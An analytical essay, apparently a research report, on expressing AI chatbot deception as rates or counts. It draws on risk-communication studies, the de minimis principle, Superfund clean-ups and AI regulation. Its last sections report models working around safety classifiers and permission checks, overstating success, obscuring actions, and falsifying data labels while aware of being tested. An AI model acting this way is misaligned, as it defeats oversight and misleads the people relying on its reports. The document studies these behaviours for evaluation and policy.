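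However, the benchmark is easier than real life in another respect. Each of its questions has one indisputable answer that doesn't change, whereas people often ask Google about disputed matters or very recent events. The true error rate could be higher or lower than 9 percent. Google is best placed to find out, but David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified figures. Google has published a test of the underlying model on its own, which was wrong 28 percent of the time, and says that overviews do better because they draw on search results.

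Slashdot ran the story under the headline *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour*, which treats every wrong answer as a lie, but Oumi measured errors. One of them may fit this report's definition of deception. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Another looks like an honest error. The overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, and one of its sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both the right year and the wrong one. Without a breakdown of the errors, nobody can work out how many of the wrong answers were deceptions.

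The huge count also adds less here than it would for a deception rate of 0.1 percent. At an error rate of 9 percent, a person who reads ten overviews a day would see an average of almost one error a day, which is enough reason to check the important overviews. Olivier Toubia of Columbia University told Ortiz that many people avoid this conclusion by convincing themselves that their own queries all fall within the accurate 90 percent.

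### Correcting a bias or exploiting one

Bader also said that the number to worry about was "not the accuracy rate, it is the scale". He is largely right if the question is whether Google should spend more on accuracy, because the benefit of an improvement grows with the number of searches. But scale doesn't determine whether Google should show overviews at all. The Decoder points out that Oumi's analysis did not establish whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. If those results would have misled just as many people, removing the overviews would not reduce the total.

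It is hard to tell from risk ratings whether a count corrects a bias. Jie's participants rated the trip's risk at 49 out of 100 when they read the total and at 27 when they read the decimal, but there is no correct rating, so either group could be the biased one. Participants also guessed the number of infections, which can be checked, and most who read the decimal guessed too low. Giving them the count would correct that mistake, but it might also frighten them more than the facts justify, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

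Jie advises health authorities to report the total if they want to raise perceived risk, a proportion if they want to lower it as far as possible, and both if they want to lower it while still telling people the total. Jie concedes that following this advice may distort people's understanding, and leaves finding the most accurate format to future research.

A campaigner and a developer could use the same advice for opposite purposes. The advice also undermines the idea that a rate alone is neutral and only a count is spin. If a small proportion leads readers to underestimate the total, a developer that publishes only the rate benefits from that error, whether or not it intends to.

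An alarming count might correct people's tendency to treat 0.1 percent as zero if everyone made that mistake to the same degree. In the insurance experiments, though, some people ignored a 1 percent chance while others paid far too much to remove it. A frightening count would make the first group more concerned, but it would also make the second group even more anxious.

A better check is whether people keep their conclusion after seeing the other number. An official who reads that there are about 36.5 million deceptions a year may approve a $5 million repair that halves them. The count has informed that decision if the official would still approve the repair after learning that the rate is 0.1 percent, because preventing each deception costs about 27 cents. But the count, though accurate, has misled a user who gives up the chatbot after reading "100,000 a day" and would have kept it after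 reading "one in 1,000 of your conversations". Likewise, the rate has misled a regulator who closes a file after reading "0.1 percent" and would have kept it open after reading the count.

### Lower trust without better judgment

People can become more wary of an AI system without getting better at using it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested the effect of warnings on 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the familiar disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read cards, each describing a risk of language models, with an example of a bad answer to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted health conversations.

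| Average on a five-point scale | Disclaimer only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust clearly fell (d = −0.45), and it fell more when the cards described risks specific to health. Confidence dropped slightly, though the researchers had expected it to rise, and the drop could be due to chance. Many people wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

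The cards' effect depended on how much users already knew about language models. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about how the models work trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought this group's trust and confidence closer to the levels of better-informed users. People who already understood the models became more confident after reading the cards.

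Flat confidence isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who is too sure of their judgment should become less sure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measured how confident people felt, not whether they relied on the right answers, so it doesn't show whether lower trust led to better decisions.

The cards described kinds of risk and contained no deception rates or counts, so the results don't show how people would react to "100,000 a day". I suspect a count alone would do less to help users decide, because it doesn't show which conversations to doubt. Knowing that a chatbot deceives in 5 percent of the conversations where a tool fails, as in the earlier example, would be more useful to a user than knowing either 0.1 percent or 100,000, because it identifies the conversations that need checking.

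To test properly whether counts improve judgment, researchers could show people the chatbot's deception rate, its daily count or both, then set them tasks with right answers. People could estimate their own chance of being deceived in a year, or choose which of 20 chatbot answers to check, paying a little for each check. A format that raised worry without improving performance on these tasks would exploit a bias.

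### What a developer could publish

A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing six things together. In this example, graders read 200,000 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot and found deception in 200.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 conversations (0.1 percent) |
| Exposure | 100 million conversations a day |
| Count | About 100,000 deceptive conversations |
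| Period | Per day, averaged over March |
| Comparison | 2 in 1,000 for the previous model, measured in the same way |
| Uncertainty | 86,000 to 114,000 a day from sampling alone, and more if graders missed cases |

Much of this follows advice from specialists in health and crisis communication, who, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, recommend giving absolute risks rather than relative ones and expressing uncertainty as natural frequencies, such as "1 in 1,000". "Half as many deceptions as before" would go against the first recommendation because it leaves out how many there were. The work they cite includes *Making Numbers Meaningful*, a 2025 systematic review of research on communicating probabilities in health.

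Zhou and colleagues doubt that this advice can carry over to language models. They argue that people can ask a model anything, and that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm. This is a good objection to a single figure for the harm an AI system does, but the rate of a defined behaviour can still be estimated. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in roughly one reply in 480, without knowing how much harm the lies did. A developer should therefore name the behaviour it has counted, and publish separate figures for minor lies and for deceptions that could damage someone's finances or health.

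Stating the exposure lets readers who doubt the figure substitute their own, as they can with the 76,000 conversations a day. The period should suit the decision. An annual count makes sense for a repair paid for from an annual budget, and a daily count for judging how quickly an urgent fix is needed.

The comparison is needed because few people know whether 100,000 is a lot. The previous model is usually the best comparison, provided the developer uses the same unit and denominator for both. For AI Overviews, the most useful comparison would be how often people end up with a wrong answer after using ordinary search results.

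The uncertainty range should reflect doubts about the assumptions as well as sampling error. A careful version of the claim about Google would be that overviews probably give between 7 million and 25 million wrong answers an hour, if they appear on 43 to 48 percent of searches and are wrong 3 to 9 percent of the time. This is less striking than 57 million, but it lets readers see which facts would change the estimate.

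Few people will read all six parts, and a journalist will probably quote one line. The developer can at least put both the rate and the count in that line, such as "one conversation in 1,000, or about 100,000 a day". Jie's results suggest that readers will react to it much as they would to the count alone. Users also need to know their own risk, so the next line could say that someone who has one conversation a day has about a 31 percent chance of being deceived at least once in a year, if deceptions are spread evenly.

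## When a small risk may properly be ignored

Someone could understand the chatbot's deception rate, its daily count and their own yearly risk, and still call the deception negligible. This person need not be making any of the mistakes described so far. They may think that some risks are too small to bother with, and that this is one of them. In full, their argument is:

1. We may disregard any risk whose probability is below a certain threshold.
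2. The probability of deception in any one conversation is below that threshold.
3. So we may disregard deception by the chatbot.

Risk analysts call such a cutoff a de minimis threshold, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Many people in the insurance experiments behaved as if they had a threshold, but we can't infer from this whether anyone should have one.

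Disregarding a risk is different from accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that we may accept a medicine with a high risk of side effects if the expected benefit is large enough. In that case we have weighed the risk, whereas someone who applies a de minimis threshold drops it before weighing anything. A developer who decides that 0.1 percent is tolerable after comparing harms and costs is therefore not relying on the argument above.

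### How low a threshold?

The second premise fails for every threshold in this table. Three come from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), and the cancer threshold comes from Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007).

| Who uses or proposed it | Threshold | The chatbot's 0.1 percent is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 145 |
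| US regulators, for some lifetime cancer risks | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 2 trillion |

Buffon chose the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next 24 hours, which reasonable people typically ignore.

A defender can reply that these thresholds are for cancer or for gambles with enormous prizes, while most of a chatbot's deceptions do little harm. That is fair, and some versions of the principle allow for it by setting the threshold on probability multiplied by severity. But a defender who replies this way accepts a point that the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made against many risk assessors, that a low probability isn't enough by itself to make a risk acceptable. For the sake of argument, we can grant the defender a threshold of 1 in 100, and a rate of 0.1 percent is well below that.

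### The case for having one

The best argument for the first premise is that nobody can think about everything. The philosopher Martin Smith says he would ignore the risk of a fatal accident when driving to the shops. Ignoring it seems sensible when he is deciding whether to go, but not when he is deciding whether to wear a seat belt.

Adler asks whether a perfectly rational decision maker, who could calculate instantly and at no cost, would use a threshold. If this person wants the best expected result, the answer is no. For one conversation with the chatbot, the calculation would be:

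expected value = p × (value if it deceives) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not)

As p falls, the first term matters less, but it still counts unless p is zero. Adler finds no better support for thresholds in moral theories based on rights. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb that has a one in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills you, that person has wronged you, however unlikely your death was.

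Adler thinks the remaining reason, saving effort, may justify some thresholds, but nobody knows which ones. To find out whether a threshold is worth using, we would have to compare its results with those of the full calculation, which takes more work than doing the full calculation alone. He also warns that the outcomes a threshold excludes may together have a substantial probability.

Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, offers the rule of thumb that if we are reasonably ignoring one consideration, we may also ignore others that matter no more. A user who asks the chatbot for a recipe is already ignoring the chance that the oven thermostat is wrong, so they can ignore a similar chance that the chatbot lies about the recipe. Hiller adds that the rule doesn't always hold, because enough small omissions can add up to one that matters.

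Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different defence. It argues that we sometimes have good reason to treat a very improbable outcome as having no chance, because our evidence is too coarse to give it a definite probability. This argument might apply to a kind of deception that nobody has observed, but it can't apply to lying about tools, because OpenAI has measured how often that happens.

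Precautions also cost money. If very small risks are much more expensive to remove than larger ones, ignoring risks below a threshold may lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits. But as Lundgren and Stefánsson point out, some precautions against tiny risks are cheap or free, and we would skip those too if we applied the threshold strictly.

Their example is a choice between two playground paints, identical except that one contains a chemical with a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. An analyst who ignores such chances must rank the paints equally, although the one without the chemical is plainly better. Similarly, a developer who treats 0.1 percent as zero would have no reason to choose a model that never deceives over an otherwise identical one that deceives in one conversation in 1,000.

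Other writers have tried to save the principle. Aven and Seif defend it as a useful perspective in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Martin Smith has proposed defining the threshold by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) also reject this proposal, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith's version would probably not help the chatbot's defender, because something that happens 100,000 times a day is hard to call abnormal.

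### Cutting a risk into pieces

Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about one conversation and the conclusion is about all of them. To connect the two, the defender has to assume that if we may disregard each part of a risk, we may disregard the whole. That assumption would let us disregard any risk, since we can divide any risk into parts small enough to fall below any threshold.

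| What we count | Chance of at least one deception | Below 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.1 percent | Yes |
| A week of daily conversations | 0.7 percent | Yes |
| A month of daily conversations | 3 percent | No |
| A year of daily conversations | 31 percent | No |
| All users' conversations in one second | 69 percent | No |

The chatbot's risk of deceiving a user is below the threshold in each conversation but exceeds it over a year. If conversations are independent, a daily user's cumulative risk passes the threshold on the eleventh day, even though the chatbot has not changed.

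A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. The chatbot's risk of deception per conversation is too high to ignore under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. But if the chatbot writes 100 sentences per conversation, the risk per sentence is about 1 in 100,000, which is low enough to ignore.

Hiller describes the same trick with greenhouse gases. If a drive across the United States caused too much expected harm to ignore but a short drive didn't, a motorist could cross the country with a clear conscience by driving from town to town. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* applies the trick to time. The chance that a pandemic destroys civilisation between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 may be tiny, as may the chance for the next hour, but it "would be mad" to ignore a large total risk for that reason.

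Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. She discusses an obvious solution: treating two outcomes as different only if we prefer one to the other. Being misled about a web page on Monday is no better or worse than being misled about it on Tuesday, so we would count the two as one outcome. However, she notes that this can lead us to ignore every possible outcome. Suppose an overseer always prefers one fewer deception. Then each daily total is a separate outcome, and even the most likely total, around 100,000, has only about a 0.13 percent chance of occurring. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the overseer would ignore every total.

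We could instead apply the threshold to the whole system, but then no chatbot would pass. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have to deceive in fewer than one in 10 billion to keep the chance of even one deception that day below 1 in 100.

Lundgren and Stefánsson present a similar dilemma for regulators. If officials in each district judge only the local risk from a chemical, they may all find it negligible, though it is almost certain to kill someone somewhere. If officials consider the whole population instead, they must also consider future years and any other chemicals people will be exposed to, which is more than anyone can calculate. This difficulty is less severe for a chatbot, because its developer can estimate the total from its logs. But a developer who has made that estimate no longer needs a threshold to save effort.

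Kosonen, who explores theories that discount small probabilities, gives an example of a risk that is naturally divided among many people. Someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, giving everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet is likely to hit somebody. The shooter couldn't reasonably ignore that risk, even though each person at the celebration could ignore their own. The chatbot's developer is in much the same position as the shooter, and its users are like the people at the celebration, although most deceptions do far less damage than a bullet.

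Some defenders of thresholds reply that we should judge relevantly similar choices together. This is sensible, but it removes the argument for ignoring the risk, because a developer who releases a chatbot would then have to judge its 100 million daily conversations as a group.

Judging precautions one at a time can also make them seem pointless. A summary of Kosonen's work on the far future describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to succeed. If we ignore small chances of making a difference, we launch none of them, even if launching many would almost certainly stop the asteroid. A developer could likewise reject 1,000 small fixes because each prevents only a thousandth of the deceptions.

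### Small chances taken many times

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring very small chances among his "mistakes in moral mathematics". He begins with voting. A voter in a large, closely contested American state has perhaps a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of one vote is:

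(1 / 100,000,000) × 200,000,000 × average benefit per American = 2 × average benefit

An altruist therefore has reason to vote if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting, because the large number of people roughly offsets the small chance.

His other example is closer to AI deception. Suppose a nuclear reactor has many components, each with a one in a million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored chances of that size would build reactors that soon failed. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

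In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) had made the point only about chances that affect many people. In the book he added chances taken many times, and this version applies to a chatbot because each deception usually reaches one person. He also allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one in a million chance of killing one person. If the chatbot only ever had one conversation, ignoring a 0.1 percent chance of a fib would be fine.

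A defender might say that the chatbot's deceptions are harmless rather than improbable. Parfit thinks we shouldn't ignore tiny harms to very many people either, but he admits that this is less obvious. Unlike a very small chance, which is still a chance, a harm nobody could notice is plausibly no harm at all. Most of the chatbot's deceptions probably fall between these two cases. If each one wastes a minute, 100,000 a day waste about 1,670 hours.

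None of this shows that the developer must act. In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler argues that regulators should use a measure that grows with the number of people exposed, such as expected deaths, instead of one person's risk. We can use such a measure to see how large the harm is, but we still have to compare that harm with something to decide whether to act.

### Comparing the harm with the cost

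Adler's example shows why the comparison works better than a threshold. A polluting process kills ten more people a year than a cleaner one and saves $70 million. If we value each life at $6 million, the deaths cost $60 million. A person who believes in a right not to be killed will want the benefits to exceed the harm by a much wider margin, so they will forbid the process. If the risks were 100 times smaller and the savings the same, they might permit it. But if the risks and the savings were both 100 times smaller, they should forbid it again, even though nobody would then face more than a one in a million chance of death.

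We can do the same for deception. Let h be the average harm from one deception, c the cost of a safeguard per conversation, and e the share of deceptions that it prevents. The safeguard is worth its cost if e × p × h is greater than c. The deception rate at which it just breaks even is therefore:

p* = c / (e × h)

This is a threshold of a sort, but it comes out of the comparison and differs from case to case.

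Suppose a second AI model can check each conversation for 0.2 cents and prevent 90 percent of deceptions. The next table compares our chatbot, whose deceptions we assume do 10 cents of harm on average, with a pharmacy's chatbot that answers questions about medication. The pharmacy's chatbot deceives at the same rate, but its deceptions do $50 of harm on average, because one in 1,000 leads to an injury that costs $50,000.

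| | General chatbot | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Deceptions per day | 100,000 | 10 |
| Daily cost of checking | $200,000 | $20 |
| Daily harm prevented | $9,000 | $450 |
| Break-even deception rate | about 2.2 percent | about 0.004 percent |

The general chatbot's developer is right to tolerate the deceptions, at least until checking becomes cheaper. The pharmacy would be wrong to do so, even though it has only one ten-thousandth as many. Both conclusions would hold even for someone who counts the harm as ten times greater because they think deception wrongs people beyond the money they lose.

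The first answer depends heavily on the assumed average harm of 10 cents per deception. If one in 10,000 of the general chatbot's deceptions costs somebody $50,000, the average rises by $5, and checking prevents more than $450,000 of harm a day for $200,000. There would be ten such cases a day, or one in every 10 million conversations, so a developer who ignored anything rarer than one in a million would leave out the cases that should determine whether to check.

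When a repair is paid for once, the break-even rate also depends on traffic and how long the repair is used. The $5 million repair described earlier costs 27 cents per deception prevented in its first year, which is too much if each deception does 10 cents of harm. Over three years of use, the cost falls to about 9 cents, and the repair is worthwhile. A developer could make the repair look wasteful by counting only the first year, or worthwhile by assuming three years of use when a new model will replace the current one in six months.

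If no affordable safeguard exists, the developer has to compare the chatbot with whatever people would use instead. Suppose they would turn to web searches that mislead them three times in 1,000. Withdrawing the chatbot would then raise the number of people misled each day from 100,000 to 300,000. If searches misled them only once in 2,000 times, the chatbot would mislead 50,000 more people a day than searches. At 10 cents each, that is $5,000 of extra harm a day, but an extra benefit of even a hundredth of a cent per conversation would outweigh it. This comparison can justify keeping the chatbot, but not leaving out a safeguard that is worth its cost.

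### Which dismissals are mistakes

A chatbot's deception is not negligible merely because it is improbable in each conversation. That reasoning might happen to lead the general chatbot's developer to the right decision, but it could lead the pharmacy to the wrong one. A developer can defensibly call the deception negligible compared with the cost of preventing it if the developer has estimated the harm, including the rare serious cases, and will reconsider when the traffic or the cost changes.

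A safety team without time for such estimates can still use a threshold to decide what to examine first. It should base the threshold on expected harm across all conversations, and someone has to add up the harm from the behaviours the team sets aside. If the team ignores any behaviour that does less than $1,000 of harm a day, 500 behaviours that each do $900 of harm a day would cost users $450,000 a day.

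Users can often reasonably ignore a risk that a developer can't, because precautions cost users more. Suppose a pharmacy customer needs a minute to check an answer and values that minute at 25 cents. At a deception rate of 0.1 percent, checking is worthwhile only if a deception would do more than $250 of harm. For the pharmacy's automatic check, the threshold is about $2.20. If the average harm is $50, most customers are right to ignore the risk even though the pharmacy should check the same conversations.

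## Whether developers and regulators make these errors

We can't assume that developers and regulators judge small risks as badly as the public does, because they have training, calculators and colleagues who can object. The players who left their farms uninsured were also taking part in a game. But a pharmacy that skipped the automatic check because deception "hardly ever happens" would be making the same mistake.

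Two kinds of evidence would help settle whether developers and regulators make these errors: experiments in which they judge the same rate differently when its format changes, and real decisions in which they ignore how many people are exposed to a risk.

In a similar experiment, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. 21 percent refused when they read that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, and 41 percent refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one. The effect might be smaller for AI deception, since a violent patient is much easier to picture than a small lie about a web page. Still, this result and the physicians' misreading of a positive test result suggest that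 expertise does not reliably prevent these errors.

Researchers could test a developer's safety team in the same way. They would tell everyone that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. They would then tell half the team that it deceives in 0.1 percent of those conversations, tell the other half that it deceives in 100,000 of them, and ask everyone how much a fix is worth. Both halves would have the same information, so a large difference between their answers would have to come from the format.

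There are also theoretical reasons to expect errors from officials. Viscusi and Gayer (2015) argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that officials have the same psychological biases as everyone else and also face pressure from a public that has them. A consumer who misjudges a risk suffers the consequences, while an official usually doesn't, so the official has less reason to learn. By this argument, AI developers fall somewhere in between, because they lose customers when their chatbot deceives people, but only if somebody notices.

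Viscusi and Gayer also describe the opposite view, that training and temperament lead officials to reason carefully where the public relies on impulse. To find out which view is right, we have to look at what officials decide.

### Waste sites with hardly anyone near them

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, studied 150 sites where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a clean-up plan in 1991 or 1992. For each site, the agency had estimated the cancer risk to one person who might be exposed but had not considered how many such people there were.

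Under EPA guidance, a site generally didn't need cleaning up if it gave a person less than a one in 10,000 chance of cancer over a lifetime, provided that other health risks were low and the site wasn't harming the environment. If the chance was between one in a million and one in 10,000, managers could still order a clean-up, but they had to explain why it was necessary. Two invented sites show what this rule leaves out:

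| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 | 1 million |
| Each person's lifetime risk of cancer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected cancers | 0.01 | 10 |
| What the guidance implies | Clean up | Clean up only with a special explanation |

Viscusi and Hamilton estimated the missing totals, the number of cancers expected over 30 years, by combining the EPA's chemical measurements with data on how far the contamination had spread, who used the groundwater and how many people lived nearby. Individual risks were high, at one in 10,000 or more at 126 of the 145 sites with any cancer risk. But so few people were exposed that the estimate reached one case at only ten sites. The median clean-up would prevent 0.017 cancers, and the median cost per cancer prevented was $384 million.

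The 150 sites were expected to cause 731 cancers, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. Sites where clean-up cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented accounted for about 3 percent of the $2.2 billion budget and 96 percent of the expected cancers. Using less cautious assumptions about exposure and some discounting of future cancers, Viscusi and Hamilton calculated that 95 percent of the money removed only 0.5 percent of the cancer risk.

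Sunnyvale strongly affects these ratios because it had 89 percent of the expected cancers, and a different sample might have produced less lopsided ones. The median is more robust because one extreme site hardly affects it.

The EPA estimated individual risk cautiously. It assumed that people drank two litres of contaminated water a day for 30 years, when the averages were 1.4 litres and nine years. It also assumed that houses would be built on any site where they could be. For the worst exposures through eating soil or drinking water, its risk estimates averaged 20 times those that Viscusi and Hamilton calculated from average values. Analysts put a great deal of work into estimating individual risk but left out the number of people exposed, which they also needed to calculate an expected count.

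The EPA spent heavily on high rates that affected few people, which is the opposite of dismissing rare deception. But a regulator that judged AI systems this way would make both mistakes. It would order repairs to a chatbot that deceives in 1 percent of its 1,000 daily conversations, or ten a day, and leave alone one that deceives in 0.1 percent of 100 million, or 100,000 a day.

### Why the officials ignored exposure

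The clean-up decisions ignored exposure, but that doesn't prove the officials had failed to think of it, because they were following rules. Congress had told the EPA to favour permanent treatment over cheaper remedies and to apply standards from other environmental programmes. But it had not told the agency to measure risk to one person instead of the whole population, which Viscusi and Hamilton say was the EPA's own choice.

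In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied cleanup decisions at 130 hazardous waste sites. They found that how clean regulators decided to make a site depended largely on political factors and on biases in risk perception, which were consistent with anchoring and with judging a risk by how easily it comes to mind. Regulators also treated risks to possible future residents much like risks to current ones. Political factors affected the cost per cancer prevented, especially at the sites where cleanup was least cost-effective.

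This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing the psychological errors in officials' real decisions, but it is still indirect, because a decision that fits a bias can have another cause. An official who spends more on a notorious site may have overestimated its danger, or may have judged the danger correctly but given in to angry residents.

The officials may also have had a good reason to focus on individuals. In *The Superfund Debate* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), a review of the book that came out of this research, Katherine Probst argues that choosing between individual and population risk is a matter of values. Regulators who consider only the total, she argues, will leave pollution in place unless its victims are "lucky enough to be many in number". Probst also objects that the analysis measured benefits mainly in cancers prevented. At mining sites, which are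 among the most expensive to clean up, the main danger is often damage to the nervous system from lead.

Her argument about fairness applies to AI too. If 1 percent of users face a 10 percent deception rate because of what they ask about, a regulator shouldn't ignore them just because they are few. But that doesn't justify disregarding a low risk that millions of people share. The EPA could have met Probst's objection by acting when either the individual risk or the total risk across the population was high.

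Even the assumption about future residents had some basis, because Superfund arose partly from Love Canal in New York State, where developers built houses on a former industrial site. But in 1995 the EPA changed its policy to base clean-ups on how people were likely to use the land.

### Laws that count people

Some rules do take into account the number of people harmed. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the US Federal Trade Commission set out three conditions for calling a business practice unfair to consumers. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the practice must not bring benefits that outweigh it. The Commission said it was not concerned with trivial harms, but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

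We can apply these tests to the general chatbot, which we assumed deceives users 100,000 times a day and does 10 cents of harm each time. The harm adds up to $3.65 million a year, which could well be substantial even though no single user loses enough to complain about. Users could hardly have avoided it, since they don't notice most deceptions. The FTC accepts that consumers could in theory hire experts to test every product, but says this may cost too much to be practical.

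The result of the remaining test depends on which practice the FTC evaluates. If the practice is offering the chatbot at all, the benefits probably outweigh the harm. If it is leaving a known fault unrepaired, the FTC would compare the harm with the cost of the repair, much as in the break-even calculation for a safeguard. The letter covers only unfair practices and sets aside the Commission's separate power over deceptive ones.

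Scale also matters under the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harmful effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products and companies that build on the model. When officials decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they can consider its number of registered users, and they presume it has a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

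These provisions affect which developers have extra duties, but don't require them to publish a count of deceptions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words, and report each serious incident individually.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, focuses even more on single events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. If each of the chatbot's deceptions did $50 of harm that counted as property damage, the total would reach $1 billion in 200 days, but the law would treat it as a catastrophe only if a court accepted that one faulty model was one incident.

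That doesn't mean California's legislators made the error of per-interaction framing. They wrote SB 53 to deal with disasters, and other laws cover small harms to consumers. SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of deception, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A single lie about a disabled monitor might meet this definition even though a million lies about web pages would not.

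### "Rare" and "very low"

Developers write their own descriptions of how often their models misbehave, usually in a system card. Two cards from September 2026 do this differently.

OpenAI forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave by having it write the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, using simulated tools. A monitor rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Anthropic instead monitored real use of Claude Mythos 5.1 within the company. The table compares OpenAI's results with the executive summary of Anthropic's card.

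| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Misalignment at severity 3 or above | Working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or launching subagents without those checks |
| Unit | Simulated coding task | Monitored completion |
| Rate | 0.063 percent | Below 0.01 percent |
| Number of cases | 34 in 54,218 | Not in the summary |
| Description | "very low" | "rare" and "very rare" |

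Readers of OpenAI's card can calculate how many cases to expect at any level of use. At a million similar tasks a day, Astra would produce about 630 such cases, or between roughly 430 and 880 allowing for chance. The card also reports 73 cases for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. But OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so applying the rate to all of Astra's traffic would be a guess.

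The companies counted different things, so the lower percentage for Mythos 5.1 doesn't show that it behaves better than Astra. At 0.01 percent per completion, the rate for a task with seven completions would be higher than Astra's.

"Very low" fairly describes 0.063 percent of tasks. However, OpenAI says that misaligned behaviour is most often of low severity, such as claiming more success than the model had, and the monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62 percent of tasks. Those flags also cover faults other than deception, so this isn't a deception rate, but someone who remembers only "very low" will have the wrong idea of how often Astra overstates its work.

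In its summary, Anthropic describes how serious the behaviour is as well as how often it occurs, and says that Mythos 5.1 was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. A developer who gives this relevant information isn't dismissing the behaviour only because it is infrequent. In an April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly acknowledged that previous versions had actively obscured what they did "in rare cases", and judged that this did not imply a significantly higher risk.

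A low failure rate can also lead people to use a model more and supervise it less. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company found the model so reliable that it came to use it quite broadly, often with less supervision than earlier models had. In the rare cases where the model failed, it sometimes did things that Anthropic found "quite concerning". If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, an overseer who looks only at the rate will see an improvement, even though the number of incidents has gone up by half. With less supervision, people may also catch fewer of those incidents.

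### What a percentage can't tell us about its author

Developers have reasons to report these percentages even if they don't think about one interaction at a time. A percentage lets them compare two models that they tested on different numbers of conversations. It also avoids revealing how much traffic they have, which competitors and investors would like to know. And a simulated task has no daily count, because nobody carried it out for a real user.

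Developers also have a commercial interest in figures that sound small. A company that knows its chatbot deceives users 100,000 times a day, but publishes "0.1 percent" because that looks better, has not made an error of judgment. Its readers may make one, and the company may deserve criticism for encouraging it. Since the company already knows the count, telling it the number would not help, but a rule requiring it to publish the number might.

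We could learn more from a developer's internal budget decisions than from the wording of its system cards, because the budget isn't written to impress outsiders. Suppose a chatbot's traffic grows tenfold while its deception rate stays at 0.1 percent. A team that considers the total number of deceptions should now be willing to pay about ten times as much for a repair that costs the same at any scale. If the team's budget for the fault doesn't change, and nobody can give a reason, that would be fairly good evidence of per-interaction framing.

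Some public evidence counts against the claim that developers make these errors. Anthropic researchers calculated that a rate of 0.076 percent could mean 76,000 conversations a day. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, which it says takes significant computing resources. A company that regarded 0.063 percent as zero would have little reason to do this, except perhaps to reassure regulators.

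Outside testers can be just as wary of low rates. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that the low rates in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time and the model often showed awareness of being tested.

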